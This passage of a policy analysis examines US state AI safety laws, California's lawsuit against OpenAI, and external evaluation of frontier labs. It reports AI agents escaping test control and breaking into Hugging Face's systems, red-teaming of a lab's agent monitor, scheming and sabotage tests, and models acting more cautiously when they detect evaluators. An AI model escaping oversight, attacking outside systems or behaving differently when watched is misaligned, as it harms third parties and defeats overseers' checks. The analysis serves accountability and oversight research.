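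SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore does not cover discrimination by a biased hiring tool, even if it harms a large number of applicants.

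| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Continuous, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set |
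| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, this extends to statements about following their framework | Continuous |

A company has a defence against the last duty if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

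SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the company chooses the approach. If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with pathogens, the developer breaks the law by releasing a model without that test. A developer that promised only to consider outside tests complies if it considers one and decides against it, although its model may be just as dangerous. SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or let California block a release.

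The 30-day rule on changes also gives developers some leeway. A developer could drop a test from its framework on 1 March, release a model without the test on 2 March, and publish the new framework with its reasons on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old version bound the company until the new one was published, but the text is unclear on this point.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of a model that breaks into another company's computers and have no clear duty to report it. California's emergency services office receives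 the reports, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must give lawmakers an anonymised summary each year.

SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

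### What a $1 million penalty can do

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no fine under the law for failing to do so.

OpenAI's finance chief said that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is 0.005% of that amount. An EU fine of 3% of the same revenue would be $600 million.

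Following a safety plan can easily cost more than $1 million. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security for training and testing its models. It said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). If a one-week delay cost OpenAI only 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose almost $4 million. By the earlier inequality, a company that cared only about profit would pay the fine and skip the delay, even if it was certain to be caught.

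The real deterrent is probably somewhat larger. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a prosecutor could treat each missing test as a separate violation. A public finding that a company misled the state could also drive away customers or worry investors, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November 2026. But the harm to a company's reputation would depend on how much customers and investors care.

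### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can update detailed rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. At the revenue used above, OpenAI takes in that much in less than an hour and a half. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

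The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own safety plan allowed the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. The final law leaves out the ban on unsafe releases and instead holds companies to their own safety plans.

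Illinois's SB 315 adds the most to California's model because it requires annual independent audits from 2028. Under SB 53, outsiders can compare a framework with a system card and notice that a promised result is missing, but they can't tell whether staff ran a test properly or whether the security team restricted access to model weights. An auditor with access to the company might find out, which would raise the chance of discovery, q. If the auditor checks a company only against its own framework, though, a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

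Developers that operate in all three states will probably follow the strictest rule on each point. A company that has to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little from waiting another 12 days to tell California. Illinois's audits could also produce evidence about practices that California and New York regulate but don't inspect.

### Influence in both directions

The text of SB 53 shows that legislators had company practice in mind. They wrote in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This is stronger evidence of borrowing than the law's similarity to the Seoul commitments.

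In May 2026, OpenAI then published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, which requires such a policy document. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework's main promise is that OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI will assign the model one of three tiers for each risk, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

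State law doesn't fully explain OpenAI's choice of risks, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess the same four risks that OpenAI chose. OpenAI seems to have written one document for several governments, which suggests that a detailed code in one place can influence what companies promise under a looser law elsewhere.

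While California was debating SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI proposed that the state treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds objected that such agreements are often voluntary arrangements for particular tests, need not produce public results and are not enforceable under California law. The enacted text contains a much narrower provision, which lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if the state has found the federal requirements equivalent or stricter.

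The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 as "reverse federalism", under which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. National law would then require a practice that OpenAI and other companies began as their own policy and that states later wrote into law.

People move between AI companies and governments. Since the Carnegie report on how California should implement SB 53 was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves spread scarce expertise, but they also mean that the people interpreting the law and the people following it may have similar ideas about what is reasonable.

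### The federal position

No federal law requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to restrain state AI laws. It created the task force that challenges those laws in court, directed officials to list burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. But the order can't repeal SB 53 by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

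In early June 2026 the White House issued another order, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The administration also has stronger powers over particular models, and later that month it used export controls to freeze Anthropic's. But using these powers case by case gives other developers little idea of what they need to do.

Congress has several proposals to consider. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a Great American AI Act, and Senator Cantwell wants independent audits before release. For the states, the main question is whether a federal law would set a minimum or replace their own laws. If Congress copied California's duties and overrode all three state laws, developers would have one set of rules, but the Illinois audits would disappear before anyone had carried one out. If it set only a minimum, Illinois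 could keep its audits and other states could learn whether the audits were worth the cost.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any major model released since May: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards had no sections matching the four risks and did not mention the tiers.

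OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements.

This answer is reasonable for hacking, because OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, "critical", and published the evaluation. A reader would learn little more from a number between one and three. The answer is much weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. If so, OpenAI can't rely on that older framework to show that it did what the newer one promised.

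OpenAI may have assessed loss of control without publishing the results. That would make the alleged breach less serious but might not eliminate it, since SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. The Attorney General could find out whether OpenAI did the assessment by asking for its internal records.

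OpenAI's penalty would be at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation. If each missing tier counted separately, four risks across three releases would make 12 violations and raise the maximum to $12 million, or 0.06% of $20 billion.

An earlier dispute was also about OpenAI's promises. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI said its wording was ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), the group replied that OpenAI should in that case have clarified the rule before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

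Google has faced a similar question. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Model Republic asked about new risk evaluations for its article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. The article points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

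Both disputes show a weakness in making companies follow their own rules. The company writes the rule, interprets it and holds most of the evidence about whether it complied. A court can eventually reject the company's interpretation, but by then customers may have been using the model for months. As of early December 2026, none of these allegations appears to have led to a public penalty under SB 53.

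### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached outside systems. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

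The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win on the safety statements, the state generally has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but need not prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That part of the claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised.

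The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Courts have traditionally applied nuisance law to problems such as polluted water and blocked roads, so OpenAI will probably dispute that it applies to software testing.

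The complaint does not present SB 53 as a separate ground for the suit. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and IBTimes UK describes the same two claims. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" business practice. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct when the policy is a company's published framework.

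Bonta may have had practical reasons to rely on the older laws. The July attack injured nobody, so it is unclear whether it was a critical safety incident under SB 53. The newer law also provides for a modest fine, whereas the state is asking for:

- court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices;
- the return of money or property it gained through unfair competition;
- the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct;
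- penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The last figure is small, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. Two OpenAI entities are defendants, so each violation could cost them a combined $5,000. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation each, 80 incidents would cost $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each Californian who saw a misleading statement, the maximum for one million people would be $5 billion. California courts have counted this way to some extent before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants after courts counted many individual deceptive communications, at $1,250 each.

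The court orders could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or report regularly on escapes, and could punish the company for disobeying. SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for such orders.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint disputes that OpenAI was cooperative, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The fact that other labs share the problem is a reasonable argument against treating OpenAI as uniquely careless,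 but it doesn't show that the company's statements were true. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta could also try to enforce the security commitments OpenAI made in 2025. They include an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, and are part of a binding agreement the company signed when he cleared its restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI can't change that agreement on its own, though it can change its published frameworks.

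### Consumer law beyond California

Florida had already used consumer law against OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a case accusing the company and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's case mostly concerns models that OpenAI was still testing, rather than a product people were already using.

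The Federal Trade Commission can apply a similar rule nationally. Under federal law, a company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The agency's current investigation, which an official confirmed in September 2026, covers developers including Anthropic and OpenAI but is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

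This law could make voluntary pledges, including the White House Accord, somewhat enforceable. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could act without a new statute. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of a 2012 privacy order.

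Deception law also mainly protects people misled by a company's claims, such as a hospital that chooses a model because of a false safety claim. Some of the most serious risks fall on people who never relied on those claims. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the harm didn't depend on whether Hugging Face had believed anything OpenAI said. Claims of nuisance or unfair conduct fit this kind of harm better, since neither requires the victim to have relied on a promise.

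Four non-profits have tried to use the Unfair Competition Law against several developers at once. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and argues that none has a realistic plan to prevent continued harm. It could go further than SB 53 by asking a court to judge the plans themselves. However, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which the Attorney General doesn't have to do.

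### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

A company that can be sued for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one. Suppose three developers each release ten models and have outsiders test eight of them. They behave identically but have written different things:

| Developer's written promise | Risk of a deception claim | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Outsiders will test every model before release" | Real, because two models went untested | Two violations, with penalties of up to $2 million |
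| "Outsiders will test models where appropriate" | Low | Probably compliant |
| No published plan | Very low | In breach for having no framework |

The first developer told the public the most and faces the most liability for its statements. Under consumer law alone, its lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish nothing. SB 53 removes that option by requiring large developers to have a framework that addresses all ten subjects, but the first developer would still be better off copying the second.

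California has seen something similar with a privacy law that, since 2004, has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Policies became almost universal, but the law didn't require companies to collect less data, and many wrote long policies that reserved broad rights to use it.

There is only weak evidence that SB 53 has already had this effect on safety frameworks. Anthropic replaced its general pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons and had widened the pledge's exceptions long before. The fines are also too small to explain much, since fines too low to make a profit-seeking company keep an expensive promise are also too low to deter it from making one. Lawsuits like California's, which carry much larger potential penalties, give companies a stronger reason to be vague.

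The plaintiffs' use of companies' own warnings could also make companies less candid. The non-profits' complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share-sale documents that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Executives who read the complaint may say less in interviews. Anthropic has less freedom to omit the insurance warning, because securities law requires companies selling shares to disclose important risks.

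Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of vague promises by specifying more of the plan themselves. For example, a statute could require outside testing for every model above a certain level of ability and allow exceptions only if the company published its reasons. The first two developers in the table would then have the same duty. But a legislature might require a test that soon becomes useless, which is why lawmakers deferred to company plans in the first place. A regulator with the power to update the requirement could respond faster, but it would need staff who understood the tests.

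A developer that publishes no safety plan could still be sued for nuisance if its testing endangered the public, because nuisance claims don't depend on promises. It might even do worse in court than a rival that could show a sensible plan and records of following it.

OpenAI could start publishing its risk tiers, which would mean that the law and the complaint had changed its practice. It could instead delete them from the framework, but SB 53 would then require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

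## Outside evaluators and auditors

Because OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, outsiders could not tell whether the company had assessed its newest models for loss of control. An external evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal records could probably have found out. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let external evaluators work inside their companies, on quite different terms.

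### From a company's claim to a published finding

Most outside checks go through the same six steps. METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports illustrates several of them.

1. The evaluator and the company choose a claim to check. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research.
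2. The company provides access. METR drew on a version of an Anthropic report with five passages the public never saw, as well as a draft of an internal review.
3. The evaluator tests the claim, by experimenting on the model or by questioning the evidence. METR had answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.
4. The evaluator reaches a conclusion and explains what it depends on. METR tried to mark the places where it relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.
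5. The company asks for redactions.
6. The evaluator publishes. METR issued its review and then an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the update anticipated.

A company can weaken the check at almost any of these steps, starting with the choice of which claim the evaluator examines. For example, an evaluator invited to test whether a model can help make a pathogen won't find out if half the staff can copy the model's weights.

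A reassuring result also means little unless readers know how hard the evaluator looked for problems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators should disclose which system they tested, with what tools and resources, how they drew out its abilities and how they validated the results.

Redactions create a similar problem, because readers can't judge the importance of something they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addressed this by stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to rely on the companies' own judgment of what was important.

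### Testing a model, auditing a company and working inside one

Testing a model is the most established kind of outside check. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This finding is useful, but it would also hold if all of the models were somewhat dangerous.

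Government bodies also test models. OpenAI credits CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute with concrete improvements to its systems. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company has little obvious reason to invent flaws that someone else found.

An audit compares what a company did with what it promised. If a framework requires two outside tests of every new model, an auditor would ask for the results and the record of who approved the release. Someone who only tests the model may never see either. Illinois will require yearly audits, and the outside checks of Anthropic's procedures are voluntary audits.

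Embedded evaluators can examine systems that nobody can test from outside the company, such as those that monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. An embedded team could also test models and audit the company's promises, but adding these tasks would leave less time for each.

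### The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI's embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies said that evaluators should control their own findings. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with negotiations over the details, who said that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

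Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms in the table come from descriptions by the companies and evaluators, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and an analysis by Zvi Mowshowitz.

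| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company computers, office space and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the task; no access to Slack, where staff message each other |
| Staff contact | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo and Transluce may speak with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
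| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A specific task for each assessor |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
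| Payment | None, under METR's general policy on risk assessments | None for METR; unclear for the other three |

OpenAI's four assessors have different jobs. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

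The details of Apollo's terms with OpenAI affect what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from computer logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

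Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes, the lack of Slack access and the limits on talking to staff. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the announcements themselves.

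Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. The three may well resent OpenAI, but they also know better than most how it deals with evaluators.

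OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It said it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the list.

The reply is correct that there is no agreed standard, although several groups have proposed terms. In October, METR called for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions, and more than 200 researchers have signed a letter with similar demands. But Altman's promise didn't depend on an agreed standard. Employees can generally talk to colleagues without permission, and by November OpenAI could have used Anthropic's agreement as a model. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

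Comparing only the best part of Anthropic's programme with all of OpenAI's is slightly unfair. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is stricter than Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI has also brought in four organisations with different skills, which may notice things that a single team would miss.

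Mowshowitz points out a more serious weakness in OpenAI's programme, which is that none of the four assessments is mainly about whether the company follows its own safety practices. The programme may support OpenAI's promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, as the company says, but nobody in the first phase appears to be responsible for checking for problems like the missing risk tiers.

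### Choosing and paying the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Leniency lowers q, the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality. If an auditor finds half of all breaches but reports only a fifth of those, q is 0.1, the level at which the company in the example broke its promise.

Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks, though companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models). METR still can't do the work without that access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

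METR and Redwood have been unusually open about the pressures on outside evaluators. Their investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned as two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They then edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that their decisions about drafting and redaction had been affected by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A firm that depends on fees will probably feel this pressure more than a non-profit that takes none.

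Business ties can go beyond fees. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work for OpenAI may be excellent research, but it looks more like technical help than an independent audit.

Working alongside a company's staff can also weaken auditors' independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the same article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agreed that auditors who join the Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he insisted that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to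 explain them. Both concerns seem partly right, so keeping evaluators away from staff would be a poor solution. Replacing some of the audit team every year would be better, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial, run with the regulator, that tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

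The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- plants no longer chose their auditors, whom the researchers assigned at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

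Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

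Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest amount compared with the normal differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. Because plants did not choose their group, selection can't explain the difference. No study of outside checks on frontier AI has comparable evidence of reduced harm.

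The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Governments or an industry body could charge each developer a fee based on its revenue and use those fees to pay evaluators. Evaluators would still need access, but a developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with money.

Random assignment is harder because very few organisations can judge whether a model might sabotage its developer, whereas Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke. Assigning an evaluator at random would make little sense if only two had the right skills. A regulator or standards body could instead choose the evaluator, which would at least take the choice away from the company.

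Repeating the measurements might be easier with AI in one respect. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. Deciding which team is right is harder. The engineers in Gujarat could compare their readings with a number, but two careful teams could run the same tests on a model and disagree about whether it is safe.

Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same problem, because someone has to know the correct answer. One partial solution would be to plant flaws in a monitoring system and pay evaluators partly according to how many they find. But this would reward finding the kinds of flaws that people already know how to plant, and could draw attention away from unfamiliar ones.

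The plants in the trial also faced a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it. AI developers mostly set their own limits, so more honest audits might produce better information without making models much safer, especially in the United States. Because the researchers tested all of the changes together, nobody knows how well an AI programme would work if it copied only the central fund.

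### Too few evaluators and too little time

Independent evaluators also need the capacity to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role. By this standard, the six METR staff at Anthropic are a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he still thought the arrangement was better than nothing. Anthropic compares it to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but Krell noted that bank examiners have larger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

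Skilled evaluators are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. Money is probably a smaller obstacle for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Some of the companies' precautions would make the staff shortage worse. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If all six Accord signatories took a team the size of METR's on those terms, they would need 36 people, none of whom could compare what they saw at two companies.

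The precautions have a purpose, because an evaluator holding secrets from several developers would be an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A California bill, AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a registry of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people would have a way to report auditors' misconduct. A registry could help a regulator find auditors and avoid those with a bad record. It would not train new auditors, and if the audited company could pick from the list, the conflict of interest would remain.

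Evaluators also tend to have little time. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that one developer had given an outside evaluator at most two to three weeks of continuous access before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude that short deadlines, together with limited access and information, can make evaluations less rigorous. They also note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The researchers in the Hugging Face investigation had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

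Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, a problem that more time would not fully solve. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models adapted their behaviour to the person they seemed to be talking to, even when the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the change harder for evaluators to notice.

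Chiodo's answer is to observe models when they don't appear to detect observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both observation and tests, and embedded work has an advantage for observation. One claim Apollo will check is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Records of real work are better evidence for that than another test, provided that OpenAI's monitoring captured what happened and Apollo sees enough of the records.

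Neither programme gives evaluators the power to stop a release. If METR concluded that an Anthropic model was too dangerous, Anthropic could still release it. METR's right to publish would make that embarrassing, but only if METR finished its work in time. Transluce could not even publish a warning about a model that OpenAI used only internally.

If evaluators could veto a release, a company would have an even stronger reason to choose lenient ones, and the evaluators might sometimes be wrong. It would be safer for the company's board to receive the evaluators' findings before each release and publish its reasons if it went ahead against their advice. A regulator would also need to receive the findings, since it might act on a warning that the board ignored.

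## Whether safety commitments have changed decisions about training and release

Evaluators can't stop a release, so developers still decide whether to hold a model back. In 2026 several developers paused training, delayed models or limited what customers could do with them. It is hard to know whether their earlier safety commitments had much influence on these decisions, because many of them followed an incident that would have made almost any company more careful.

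A pause in training or release is generally better evidence that a safety commitment changed the decision when the company could have carried on without anyone noticing. As an invented example, compare 100 developers that have a safety framework with 100 similar developers that don't. If they all discover that their models have broken into someone else's computers, and 90 of the first group and 80 of the second pause training, the frameworks account for only 10 of the 90 pauses, or 11%. If they instead see a worrying result in a private test, and 50 with a framework and 10 without one hold the model back, the frameworks account for 40 of the 50 decisions, or 80%. The commitment also has to come before the trigger and call for roughly what the company did.

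### The Hugging Face incident

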